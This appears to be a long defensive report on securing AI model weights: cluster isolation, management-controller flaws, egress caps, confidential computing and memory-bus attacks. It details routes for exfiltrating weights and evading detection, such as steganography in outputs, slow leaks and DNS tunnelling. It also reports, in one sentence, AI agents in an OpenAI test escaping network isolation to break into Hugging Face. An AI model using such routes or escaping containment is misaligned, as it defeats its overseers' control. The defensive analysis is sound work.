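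The adapter and the switch both check the partition key. An intruder who controls the adapter may be able to defeat its checks, but the switch should still drop packets with the wrong key. Two recent flaws show why this second check matters. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField adapters, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. A local user with access to a "virtual function", a slice of the adapter that administrators can assign to a virtual machine, might be able to run code on the adapter. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports another flaw with the same rating, in BlueField-3.

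Switches and management software also have flaws. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026), a low-privileged user on two of NVIDIA's switch operating systems might be able to gain more privileges. This is less urgent than the adapter flaws because researchers shouldn't have switch accounts. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise IBDiagnet API Command Injection (CVE-2026-24168)* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that manages an entire InfiniBand network, but only someone who already has administrator rights there can exploit it.

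A partition does not protect its members from one another. If a laboratory puts its whole research cluster in one partition, an intruder on any host can send packets to the hosts that are training its best model. Reading data from their memory is harder because RDMA requires a further key for each region of memory a program shares, but NVIDIA classes these keys as access tokens too. An intruder on a host in the training job does not face this obstacle.

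Encryption would protect the data from somebody who taps a cable or takes over a switch, but it takes a lot of processing at these speeds. Prout, Reuther and colleagues write in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) that IPsec, a standard way of encrypting network traffic, has significant overhead and cancels many of the adapters' hardware accelerations. Attempts to add encryption to MPI, the usual software for passing messages between hosts, have seen little adoption. Some recent accelerators can encrypt the links between them as part of confidential computing. Encryption doesn't stop a compromised host from reading data that its neighbours send to it.

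### Management controllers

Each server contains a much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, and runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is switched off. Administrators use it to restart the server, see its screen, change its start-up settings and install firmware. It normally connects to a management network that researchers' jobs can't reach.

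On many servers, however, the host can send commands to its controller. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk by the head of the security company runZero, showed that a program with root on the host can manage some HPE controllers without a controller password. OpenBMC, an open-source controller system, treats commands from its own host as administrator commands. A researcher's job that escapes its container and gains root on the host may therefore take over the controller and, through it, reach the management network. If the intruder can then break into other controllers on that network, each one gives control of another host.

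Network segmentation can't stop an intruder from moving from a host to its own controller, because the two are connected by a PCIe bus inside the server. To reach a second controller, however, the intruder still has to send packets over the management network, and administrators can filter those. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which announces the talk, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that "network segmentation means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus".

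An intruder can also move from the controller to the host, as NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows. NVIDIA's researchers studied firmware from AMI, which supplies many server makers, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. From the controller, they changed how the host started up and opened a command line on it without any user's password. They also showed that the controller could turn off Secure Boot, which checks software signatures at start-up. Attestation might reveal such a change, but only if somebody checks the result before giving the host access to the weights.

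Flaws that let an intruder take over a management controller without a password are common. Moore examined about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks, nearly all of them management controllers. An intruder using previously known methods could have taken over 8.3 percent of them without a password, and the new findings raised that to 29.2 percent. These averages don't carry over to an AI cluster, which often contains thousands of copies of the same server, so nearly all its controllers have a particular flaw or none do. Moore confirmed 123 flaws, most of which require a valid login to exploit. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell, HPE, Supermicro and OpenBMC among the affected products.

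Attackers already exploit flaws in management controllers. In June 2025 CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's firmware to its list of actively exploited flaws. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first management controller flaw on the list. Moore also cites iLOBleed, a malicious program discovered in HPE controllers in 2021, which pretended to upgrade the firmware while staying in place. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports two flaws in Supermicro boards that let attackers install persistent malicious firmware. Researchers found one of them because Supermicro's patch for an earlier flaw was incomplete.

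NVIDIA and runZero both recommend an isolated management network. It should isolate the controllers from each other as well as from users. A controller has to respond to the administrators' machines but seldom needs to contact another controller, so the switches can block traffic between controllers. An intruder who takes over one controller is then confined to it, unless the administrators' machines are vulnerable.

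The controllers are isolated only if the cabling matches the plan. Some servers send the controller's traffic through the host's network port, and on some models a command can switch the controller to this arrangement. In either case, the management network's filters don't apply to the controller's traffic. Moore also points out that IPMI, the usual management protocol, requires controllers to store passwords in recoverable form. If all 5,000 controllers have the same password, an intruder can learn it by breaking into any one of them.

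Laboratories can also block the route from the host to the management controller. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole servers disable this internal channel. FAI recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the class for systems that control all the others. Many clusters probably fall short of this, because administrators rely on controllers most when something has broken and they need quick access.

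### Lincoln Laboratory's middle course

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, runs supercomputers on which almost every user writes code but few are software experts. Prout and colleagues decided to make it appear to each user that they were alone on the machine. They had considered improving the users' programs, but concluded that there were too many and that new users kept bringing untested code.

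The separation starts on the host. Users can't see each other's processes or queued jobs, and they can log in to a compute host only while one of their own jobs is running there. Hiding processes had already protected the laboratory against a Slurm flaw disclosed in 2020. The scheduler gives a whole host to one user at a time, so someone who breaks out of a container should not find another user's job running on the same host. Several of one user's jobs can share a host, which wastes less capacity than reserving a host for each job.

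On most Unix systems, the owner of a file can let everyone read it. Lincoln's modified kernel prevents this, so users can share files only through approved project groups, whose leaders decide who joins. Support staff can still publish common datasets and models to everyone. Each accelerator is visible only to the user who has reserved it, and a script clears its memory when the job ends. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users find the project groups bureaucratic. An AI laboratory could still use the same rule to stop a researcher from accidentally making a checkpoint readable to the whole company.

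For the network, the laboratory built an unusual firewall, described by Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*. An ordinary firewall goes by addresses and ports, which reveal little when the scheduler can place any program on any host and the program can choose its own port. Lincoln's goes by user. Suppose a program on host A tries to connect to one on host B:

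1. The kernel on B holds the first packet and passes it to a checking program.
2. The checking program finds out which user owns the receiving program, and queries host A for the user and groups of the sending one.
3. It allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user, or if the sender belongs to the receiving program's main group.
4. The kernel lets later packets on that connection through without another check.

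The 2016 version exempted connections to system services and to ports below 1024. Colleagues can let their programs communicate by starting them under a shared project group.

Prout and colleagues measured how much the firewall slowed traffic on a 10 Gb/s Ethernet network. They found no perceptible difference for large transfers over one connection, but a large slowdown for many short connections. In the short-connection test, each thread (a parallel strand of a program) opened 1,000 connections and sent one byte over each. With one to seven threads, the test took about 90 percent longer with the firewall on, and the delay grew significantly with eight or more. A helper library that registered new connections in advance cut the slowdown to about 35 percent for one to five threads, but gave no benefit above eight.

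Training is closer to the favourable case, because hosts set up their connections at the start and keep them open. A faster network shouldn't change the result for bulk transfers much, since only the first packet of each connection is checked. However, a job on thousands of hosts opens many connections at once when it starts, and a laboratory would need to measure the resulting delay on its own cluster.

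The firewall covers most RDMA traffic indirectly, because programs usually set up an RDMA exchange over an ordinary connection, which the firewall checks. Programs that use InfiniBand's own setup method avoid this check. Prout and colleagues list this among the remaining gaps, along with the names of files in shared temporary directories.

A more serious limit for protecting weights is that the firewall relies on host A to report who is connecting. An intruder with root on A can make it report any user, just as with the traditional file server. Lincoln's measures therefore work well against a curious colleague, a stolen account or a badly written program, but much less well once an intruder has root on a host. Oracle's partitions are useful against a host whose root user is hostile, but don't separate users within the same partition. A laboratory with many researchers on one cluster needs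 both kinds of protection.

### Where the internal boundary has to run

A weight enclave needs its own version of all four shared parts, with rules enforced outside the hosts they restrict. The storage server, not the requesting host, must control which machines can attach the checkpoint directory. The enclave also needs a scheduler whose keys exist nowhere else, a partition that the switches enforce, and a management network that controllers elsewhere in the cluster can't reach. If any of these is missing, an intruder with root on an ordinary research host may be able to bypass the enclave's main entry point.

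This boundary only has to establish which machines belong together and block other connections. It doesn't have to inspect the traffic between hosts, which would be impractical at these speeds. Setting up the boundary has become easier. NVIDIA says its ready-made InfiniBand profiles configure partitions, management keys and identifier checks in minutes, compared with hours or days before.

The main drawback is that the scheduler can no longer freely assign idle enclave hosts to other researchers. To move a host in or out of the enclave safely, staff have to clear its memory, replace its credentials, check its firmware and change its partition. Oracle has automated the partition change because its customers come and go constantly.

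The boundary gives less protection during the largest training runs. An enclave of 50 hosts may be enough to serve or adjust a model, but a frontier training run could occupy 4,000 of the 5,000 hosts. At the yearly risk of 0.1 percent per host assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of those 4,000 is compromised within a year is about 98 percent. Because the group can't be kept small, the boundary has to lower the risk to each host, mainly by keeping ordinary users' jobs out. Most researchers would then have to work on the remaining 1,000 hosts until the run ended.

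## Limiting how fast data can leave

The boundary of a weight enclave can also limit how much data leaves it. NASA's enclave for Columbia had no such limit. A limit suits model weights better than most secrets, because the weights are very large and most legitimate outputs from the machines that hold them are small. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, and a 2-terabyte model is more than 600 million times as large.

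An egress cap is a limit on how much data can leave a network in a given time. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues argue that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A cap therefore works even against attacks that nobody foresaw. Enforcing it requires measuring the amount of traffic, not reading its content. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, draws the same distinction for the links between chips, where a limit requires only the amount and rate of traffic, while a network tap collects the content. Encryption stops a firewall from inspecting a session, but the encrypted bytes still count towards a cap.

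### Removal time

The time a thief needs to carry out a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. Network engineers measure rates in bits per second, so the size in bytes has to be multiplied by eight:

removal time = (bytes × 8) ÷ (bits per second)

A 2-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 Gb/s it takes about 27 minutes to leave, and at 1 Mb/s it takes about 185 days. The last column of the table gives the times for a 4-bit copy of the same model, which is a quarter of the size.

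| Permitted rate | Full file (2 terabytes) | 4-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 32 Mb/s | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 Mb/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

A defender should plan for the last column because a thief can choose the smaller copy. The researcher's forty-minute login session in the earlier example used about 1 Mb/s, so that rate is enough for one person to work with but not for a whole laboratory.

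On its own, a cap only delays a theft. To prevent one, somebody has to notice the transfer and stop it before it finishes, so removing the data has to take longer than detecting the intruder and responding. It did not take that long when Cisco lost its source code in 2004. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post by one of the paper's authors, distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that newer models have made the stolen one much less valuable. In this scheme, a cap rules out the fastest thefts, and monitoring has to deal with those that take days or weeks.

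### What a public service does to the cap

The cap can't be lower than the traffic that has to leave. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second, where a token is a word or a piece of one and takes up about 4 bytes as text. It needs

1,000,000 × 4 × 8 = 32 million bits per second, or 32 Mb/s

At that rate the full file could leave in about six days, and the 4-bit copy in about 35 hours. The number of customers alone eliminates the months of delay at 1 Mb/s.

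Large services probably have even less margin. The post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 terabyte, which gives a removal time of one day. A reader working from published token counts suggested that each data centre produces 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that the model is also 1 to 10 terabytes, and the author largely agreed. Those ranges give a removal time of two and a half hours to ten days. Both estimates are guesses, because the companies rarely publish their output volumes or model sizes.

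A thief who used the whole capacity would block every customer's answers, and somebody would notice, so it is quieter to use only the spare capacity. A service with average traffic of 32 Mb/s might have a cap of 48 Mb/s to handle busy periods. That leaves 16 Mb/s free on average, enough to remove the full file in under 12 days and the 4-bit copy in three without delaying most answers. A cap that follows demand through the day leaves less spare capacity than one fixed at the level of the busiest hour.

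In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt predicted that a laboratory's most powerful model would produce, over its whole life, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. A thief would then need a substantial share of the outgoing capacity, which might be a serious obstacle even if the cap were too loose. The example service produces 126 terabytes in a year, or 63 times the size of the full file. A thief who spread the theft over the year would need 1.6 percent of its traffic, or 0.4 percent for the 4-bit copy. Networks can count I/O accurately enough to reveal a discrepancy that small, but few do.

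These numbers help explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits in 2024. A limit can add months to a theft with little disruption at a site that only trains models, but it may add a few days at a busy public service.

### Reducing what has to leave

The first remedy is to give customers and administrators separate exits from the enclave. If all traffic shares one exit capped at 48 Mb/s, an intruder with an administrator's account can use capacity meant for customers. With two exits, the customers' exit carries only model outputs and leads only to the AI gateway, while the administrators' exit carries only login sessions. Text sessions need very little capacity, so the administrators' exit can be capped at 0.1 Mb/s. At that rate, an intruder using it would need more than a year to send out even the 4-bit copy.

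The intruder then has to use the path that carries responses to customers, and the laboratory can make that harder too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats, content quotas and a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message that leaves the server must match a request that came in. An intruder inside the enclave then can't start a transfer unless somebody outside sends requests.

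Comparing the data sent to each customer with the billing records can reveal that accomplice. The gateway keeps a running total for each customer. A customer who has paid for 10 million tokens should have received about 40 megabytes. If the gateway has counted 400 megabytes, either the accounting is wrong or something other than answers is leaving. A thief can avoid the discrepancy by paying for all the traffic and spreading it over many accounts, so the same paper also recommends strong identity checks on the people who send requests.

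Another remedy is to keep bulky intermediate data inside the enclave. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If four-fifths of the example service's tokens are reasoning that customers never see, removing them before the boundary cuts the necessary rate to 6.4 Mb/s and lengthens the time needed to send out the full file from six days to 29. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest this, along with combining results inside the enclave and sending out only the summary. They also suggest that a powerful model could write a plan for an experiment and less capable models outside the enclave could carry it out.

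Research on a model's internal workings produces far more data than the model's answers contain. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A full record of those numbers for one token takes 3.2 megabytes, 800,000 times as much as the token's text. Any cap high enough to let such records out would be too high to be useful, so researchers have to analyse them inside the enclave, where the SL5 draft puts this work.

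Images and video cause a similar problem for commercial services. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble and send the final output. The cap on data passing between them then only has to allow for the language model's output, which is mostly text. The image generator can still send data out at a high rate, so its weights are less protected.

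### Compressing the answers

A laboratory can also compress the text before it crosses the boundary. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a limit on outgoing data then slows a thief more than it slows customers. Rinberg and colleagues compress the text with a small language model that predicts each next token of the answer. The compressor uses few bits for tokens to which the model assigned a high probability and more bits for unlikely ones. A machine outside the boundary runs the same small model to recover the exact text.

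An ordinary small model compressed the text of two large collections of real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of its size. Versions adapted to particular subjects, such as medicine, compressed it to 9 percent, or to 10 percent when the system had to choose the version from the customer's question alone. At 10 percent, the example service needs 3.2 Mb/s, and the full file takes 58 days to leave instead of six. The 4-bit copy takes about two weeks. A laboratory could build this now, but it would have to run the small model on both sides of the boundary for every answer.

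The researchers also tested a more extreme method, in which the powerful model never sends out its full answer. A weaker model outside the boundary attempts the problem, then sends the powerful one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. The researchers used Anthropic's small model Haiku as the weaker model and its large model Opus as the stronger one. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, the exchange corrected 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

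These results are weaker than they look, because on most of the easier tests Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. According to the post, the method isn't ready for production. It might suit a laboratory that has one exceptionally valuable model and can accept somewhat worse answers from it.

### Where to enforce the limit

Before setting a rate limit, a laboratory has to decide where data may go. Under a default-deny outbound rule, the network boundary blocks every connection to a destination that is not on an approved list. This prevents an intruder from sending the weights directly to a rented server.

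The list of allowed destinations can still leave gaps. Many customers of a cloud provider use the same storage addresses, so a rule that allows traffic to the laboratory's own storage account may also allow traffic to an account the intruder has opened with the same provider. Administrators also easily forget that data can leave through DNS lookups. An intruder can put a few dozen bytes of stolen data into a made-up domain name and look up its address, and ordinary DNS servers will pass the name to a server the intruder controls.

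The simplest way to limit the rate is in software. Most rate limiters use what engineers call a token bucket, though its tokens have nothing to do with a language model's. The bucket holds credits, each byte sent uses up one credit, and the bucket refills at a fixed rate. If it holds at most *b* credits and gains *r* per second, the most that can leave in *t* seconds is

*b* + *r* × *t*

The bucket's size therefore matters as well as its refill rate. A quota of 100 gigabytes a day averages only 9 Mb/s, but if the device lets the whole quota leave at once, a 10 Gb/s line can carry it in 80 seconds. A thief could remove the 4-bit copy in five such bursts on successive days, with less than seven minutes of unusual traffic in total.

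An intruder with root on a host can switch off a rate limiter or outbound rules that run on it. Putting these controls on a separate gateway helps because root on the host gives no rights there. That protection is lost if both machines accept the same administrator's password, or if a stolen cloud account can change the gateway's rules. The controls also work only if all outbound traffic has to pass through the gateway.

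Hardware can make the limit harder to change. If a link physically can't run faster than 10 Mb/s, an intruder can't use software to speed it up. Control SC-7(10) of the SL5 draft requires such a physical limit on data leaving a weight enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. The draft adds bandwidth accounting, checks for hidden data and regular tests in which staff try to get information out. It gives no standard rate, so each organisation has to set one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. According to the draft, the control works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. The draft calls for other controls where it isn't.

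The cap also restricts the laboratory's own large transfers. At 1 Mb/s, copying a new model to a second site would take half a year, so the SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the cap. This may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media, and they list the problem among their open questions.

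### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it then used. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, many of its more than 100 security controls follow the practice of other careful organisations, but its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" are more specific to protecting model weights. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to make the limits so low that an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. To set up the controls, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its detection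 of other problems.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claims a more modest effect, which is that the controls make removing "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and easier to detect. The report lists a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, which addresses the shared-address problem. According to the report, ASL-3 is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. The report also shows why a strict cap is difficult for Anthropic, which offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. Copies of several terabytes presumably have to reach those services, and the path they take would be an attractive target for a thief.

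*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, reports that Anthropic still included egress limits in its list of ten controls in August. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten, but it removed them from the public version without revealing which six they concerned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that redactions of this kind are meant to avoid informing attackers about current protections. That is a good reason to hide an alarm threshold, since a thief who knows it can stay just below it, but a weaker reason to hide a hard cap, which a thief can't exceed even after learning the rate.

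OpenAI has mostly described limits on where data can go. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described a default-deny policy for outbound traffic from its research systems, with a list of approved external paths. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company also used private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic and undisclosed detection methods for unreleased weights.

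In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, even though the test machines had no direct internet access. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that blocking direct access was not enough while the machines could reach shared services, cloud systems or private links with their own route to the internet. The agents were not stealing weights, but a thief could use the same indirect routes.

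OpenAI's report describes narrower lists of approved destinations, which also cover these indirect routes. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce the lists, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own boundary or opening a new path. The riskiest workloads can get material from the internet only through a cached service. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for unusual volumes of data. Monitoring can trigger an alarm, but unlike a cap, it doesn't guarantee that removing the weights would take a minimum amount of time. OpenAI aims to leave few or no paths out, even for an intruder who has taken over an entire cluster.

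OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these changes were very expensive and delayed research. Many workloads were still on hold in mid-August while staff moved them to the new environments. Restricting outbound traffic from the start would probably have been cheaper, because nobody would have built research tools that depended on the open paths.

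The published descriptions show that both companies take outbound traffic seriously, but neither has published a rate, so outsiders can't calculate whether a theft would take an hour or a month.

### Ways round a cap

The cap has to apply to the sum of all traffic leaving the enclave, because a thief may have several exits available at once. If a laboratory limits each of 10,000 servers to 1 Mb/s but does not limit the total, an intruder who controls all of them can take a different slice of the file from each. Together the servers can send 10 Gb/s, and the full file leaves in 27 minutes. A company with copies at several sites also has to add up the rates of those sites, because a thief can take part of the file from each.

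A thief can also get around a limit by sending the data slowly. Over 400 days, about as long as BRICKSTORM has gone undetected, a thief could remove the full file at about 0.46 Mb/s, or the 4-bit copy at less than 0.12 Mb/s. Traffic at that level is easy to miss on a busy network, but the model may be obsolete before the last piece arrives.

A thief could also compress the weights further than the 4-bit example suggests. A customer's model has to run quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that takes days to unpack or needs some retraining to recover its quality. If a method could shrink the 2-terabyte file to a twentieth of its size, removing it at 1 Mb/s would take nine days instead of 185. Before setting its cap, a laboratory should test how small a useful copy its own researchers can make.

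A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so a site that relies on a low cap also has to control its physical ports and search people and equipment. The SL5 draft requires physical media for large transfers, and these media need particular care because they give a few employees a legitimate reason to carry weights through the door.

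The model's answers are the most difficult exit to close, because an intruder can hide data in them. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then uses random numbers to choose one. An intruder who controls the server can replace some of these choices with equally natural ones that encode a few bits of stolen data. To detect this, a laboratory can record the seed that produced the random numbers, rerun the request on another machine and compare the results. Small differences are normal because some chips round numbers differently, so the check has to look for a pattern over many answers.

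*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents such a test. Staff can check it after every answer and still keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level. On four models, the test quickly detected every simulated attack that replaced tokens without using the seed. It failed to detect some attacks within 250 answers when the attacker knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder who altered every answer from the example service would leak 30,000 bits a second and need more than four years to extract the 4-bit copy. The check and the cap together therefore protect well against the theft of a whole model, even if the test never raises an alarm.

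Neither gives much protection to smaller secrets. A company may adapt a public model to its own work by training a small add-on file, often of 10 to 200 megabytes. The post on text compression estimates that a team of about 20 people sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day through its AI tools, and at that rate the add-on could leave in 20 minutes to seven hours. Algorithms are smaller still, and RAND notes that they are also in documents, messages and employees' heads, where a network limit has no effect. Encryption keys are the smallest, typically 32 bytes. If each of those 250 answers contained 500 tokens, an attacker sending 0.03 bits per token could remove about 470 bytes before the test ended. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use a stolen key to read the whole file.

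## Keeping weights encrypted on a machine the attacker controls

Encrypting stored weights is an easy way to protect them against stolen drives and carelessly shared storage accounts, since a thief can't use an encrypted copy without the key. This protection stops working when a host loads the model, because the host has to fetch the key, decrypt the file and keep the decrypted weights in memory for as long as the model runs. An intruder with root on that host can copy the weights from memory or fetch the key the same way the host does.

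Homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a computer calculate with the weights while they stay encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, so even simple image recognition takes minutes. Confidential computing is more practical. The machine decrypts the weights, but only in memory that the hardware closes to everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment or a secure enclave. Here, the term "protected environment" avoids confusion with a weight enclave, which is part of a network.

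*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), describes how to serve a model this way.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose a developer wants to serve a 1-terabyte model from a rented server with eight accelerators.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then encrypts that key with a master key held by a key service. The encrypted file can go into ordinary cloud storage.
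2. The server starts a virtual machine in the processor's protected mode, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's operating system never has. The accelerators start in a protected mode of their own.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a document that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, much like the fingerprint from verified boot. Each accelerator signs a report with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory.
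4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.
6. Customers' questions come in and answers go out through a single channel defined in advance.

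The untrusted server runs the network connection, so it carries all these messages. It can copy the key service's reply, but only the virtual machine has the private key that decrypts it. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

### An operating system nobody has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker already controls the server, the network and the storage. Most host-level hardening tries to prevent this. If the protected environment works, an intruder who escapes from a container, exploits the server's kernel or takes over its management controller can shut the model down but can't read its weights. The same is true of the cloud company's administrators.

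The defender has to trust only a few chips and the code they have attested, instead of a whole machine. The amount of code depends on the technology. Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single program, while TDX protects a virtual machine with its own operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use, but its users have to trust everything in that operating system. Hardening is therefore still needed inside the virtual machine, instead of around it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a minimal software image there too, built up from an empty one.

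This design is most useful to developers whose models run on other companies' machines, as Anthropic's do. In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced a version for such developers called Confidential Bare Metal. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated physical servers owned by cloud providers or other businesses, with hardware isolation and attestation.

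### The key service as a target

An intruder who can't read the protected memory may still be able to get the key service to release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put this service.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, and some of these services can already check attestation. But its access rules are software settings, so an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account with the provider can find the encrypted file, change the rule to give themselves access and decrypt the weights without having to break into the protected memory. The provider could do the same.

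A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to secure the connection to it and write the code that checks attestation documents. A mistake in that code could let a forged document through.

The third place to keep the master key is inside a protected environment, so that the key never exists outside it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is awkward to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage, so a key service there may have to keep its keys in memory and never switch off.

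Wherever the key service is, somebody has to maintain its list of approved fingerprints. As with signed firmware, an old version with a known flaw still passes until somebody revokes its fingerprint. An intruder can start that version, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Removing old fingerprints promptly is as important as patching, and much easier to forget, because an outdated entry causes no visible problem.

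For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a host needs to load the weights. This gives an intruder less time to misuse the service, but machines in a large cluster fail and restart every day, so staff would constantly be reconnecting it. This approach is better suited to a model that runs on a few servers.

Replacing the key doesn't protect copies that a thief already has. Someone who took the encrypted file a year ago can still open it with the key from that time, or wait for someone to find a weakness in the encryption. A laboratory should therefore apply its egress cap to encrypted weights too.

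### Approved code that leaks

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the program has a bug in how it reads customers' requests, a malicious request might let the sender run code inside the protected environment, where the decrypted weights are held. An attacker who controls the server's operating system can also attack the program with malformed replies that appear to come from storage or the key service, because the operating system carries all the program's traffic. The laboratory may find such attacks hard to notice, because the hardware that keeps intruders out of the memory also blocks the laboratory's own monitoring tools.

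The attacker may also add the leak before anyone computes the fingerprint. A compromised build machine can insert extra code, and the laboratory will then approve the altered program's fingerprint. The best remedy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is a reproducible build, in which two parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results bit by bit. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the final image.

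Operations that are harmless individually can also leak the weights when combined. An accelerator runs a long sequence of small programs that copy, multiply and move data, and a laboratory might approve each one separately. Thiergart and colleagues warn in the SL5 draft of a "composition attack", in which a compromised host calls approved operations in an order that carries the weights out. They suggest having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved order, or merging the operations into a few large programs that staff can check as a whole.

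An egress cap is a useful backstop for all these failures.

### Reading the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected memory, all requiring physical access to the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, in the path of data between the processor and memory.

| Attack | What it requires | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
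| WireTap | Access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory, and second-hand parts costing under $1,000 | The key with which the machine signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Brief access to an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 memory, and a board costing under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory, and a break of AMD's protection |
| TEE.fail | Access to a server with the newer DDR5 memory, control of its kernel, and parts costing under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, including those for TDX, and signing keys from protected AMD virtual machines |

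WireTap only listens to memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it extracts the attestation key, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it does so within 45 minutes. Battering RAM interferes with the signals so that two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker reach protected data through the unprotected address. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of this work took place, points out that maintenance staff would have enough access to carry out the attack and that it leaves no trace.

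TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for current servers. Intel (2025), in *TEE.fail*, confirms that it affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes. RAND's amateur attacker could afford the parts, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, say that hobbyists could carry it out. Getting the necessary physical access to a laboratory's servers is harder.

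The weakness behind these attacks is that the encryption is deterministic. The processor encrypts each block of data using a fixed key and the block's address:

stored value = E(key, address, data)

If the same data is written to the same address again, the encrypted value is the same, so an eavesdropper can recognise it without being able to decrypt it. When an Intel processor signs an attestation, it uses a secret random number *k*, and each group of a few bits of *k* selects an entry from a table in memory. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted entries as the processor filled the table, then recovered *k* by watching which entries it read back.

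In this signature scheme, *k* gives away the private key *d*. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and if *h* is the hash of the signed message,

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

where the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. One signature was enough to obtain the key.

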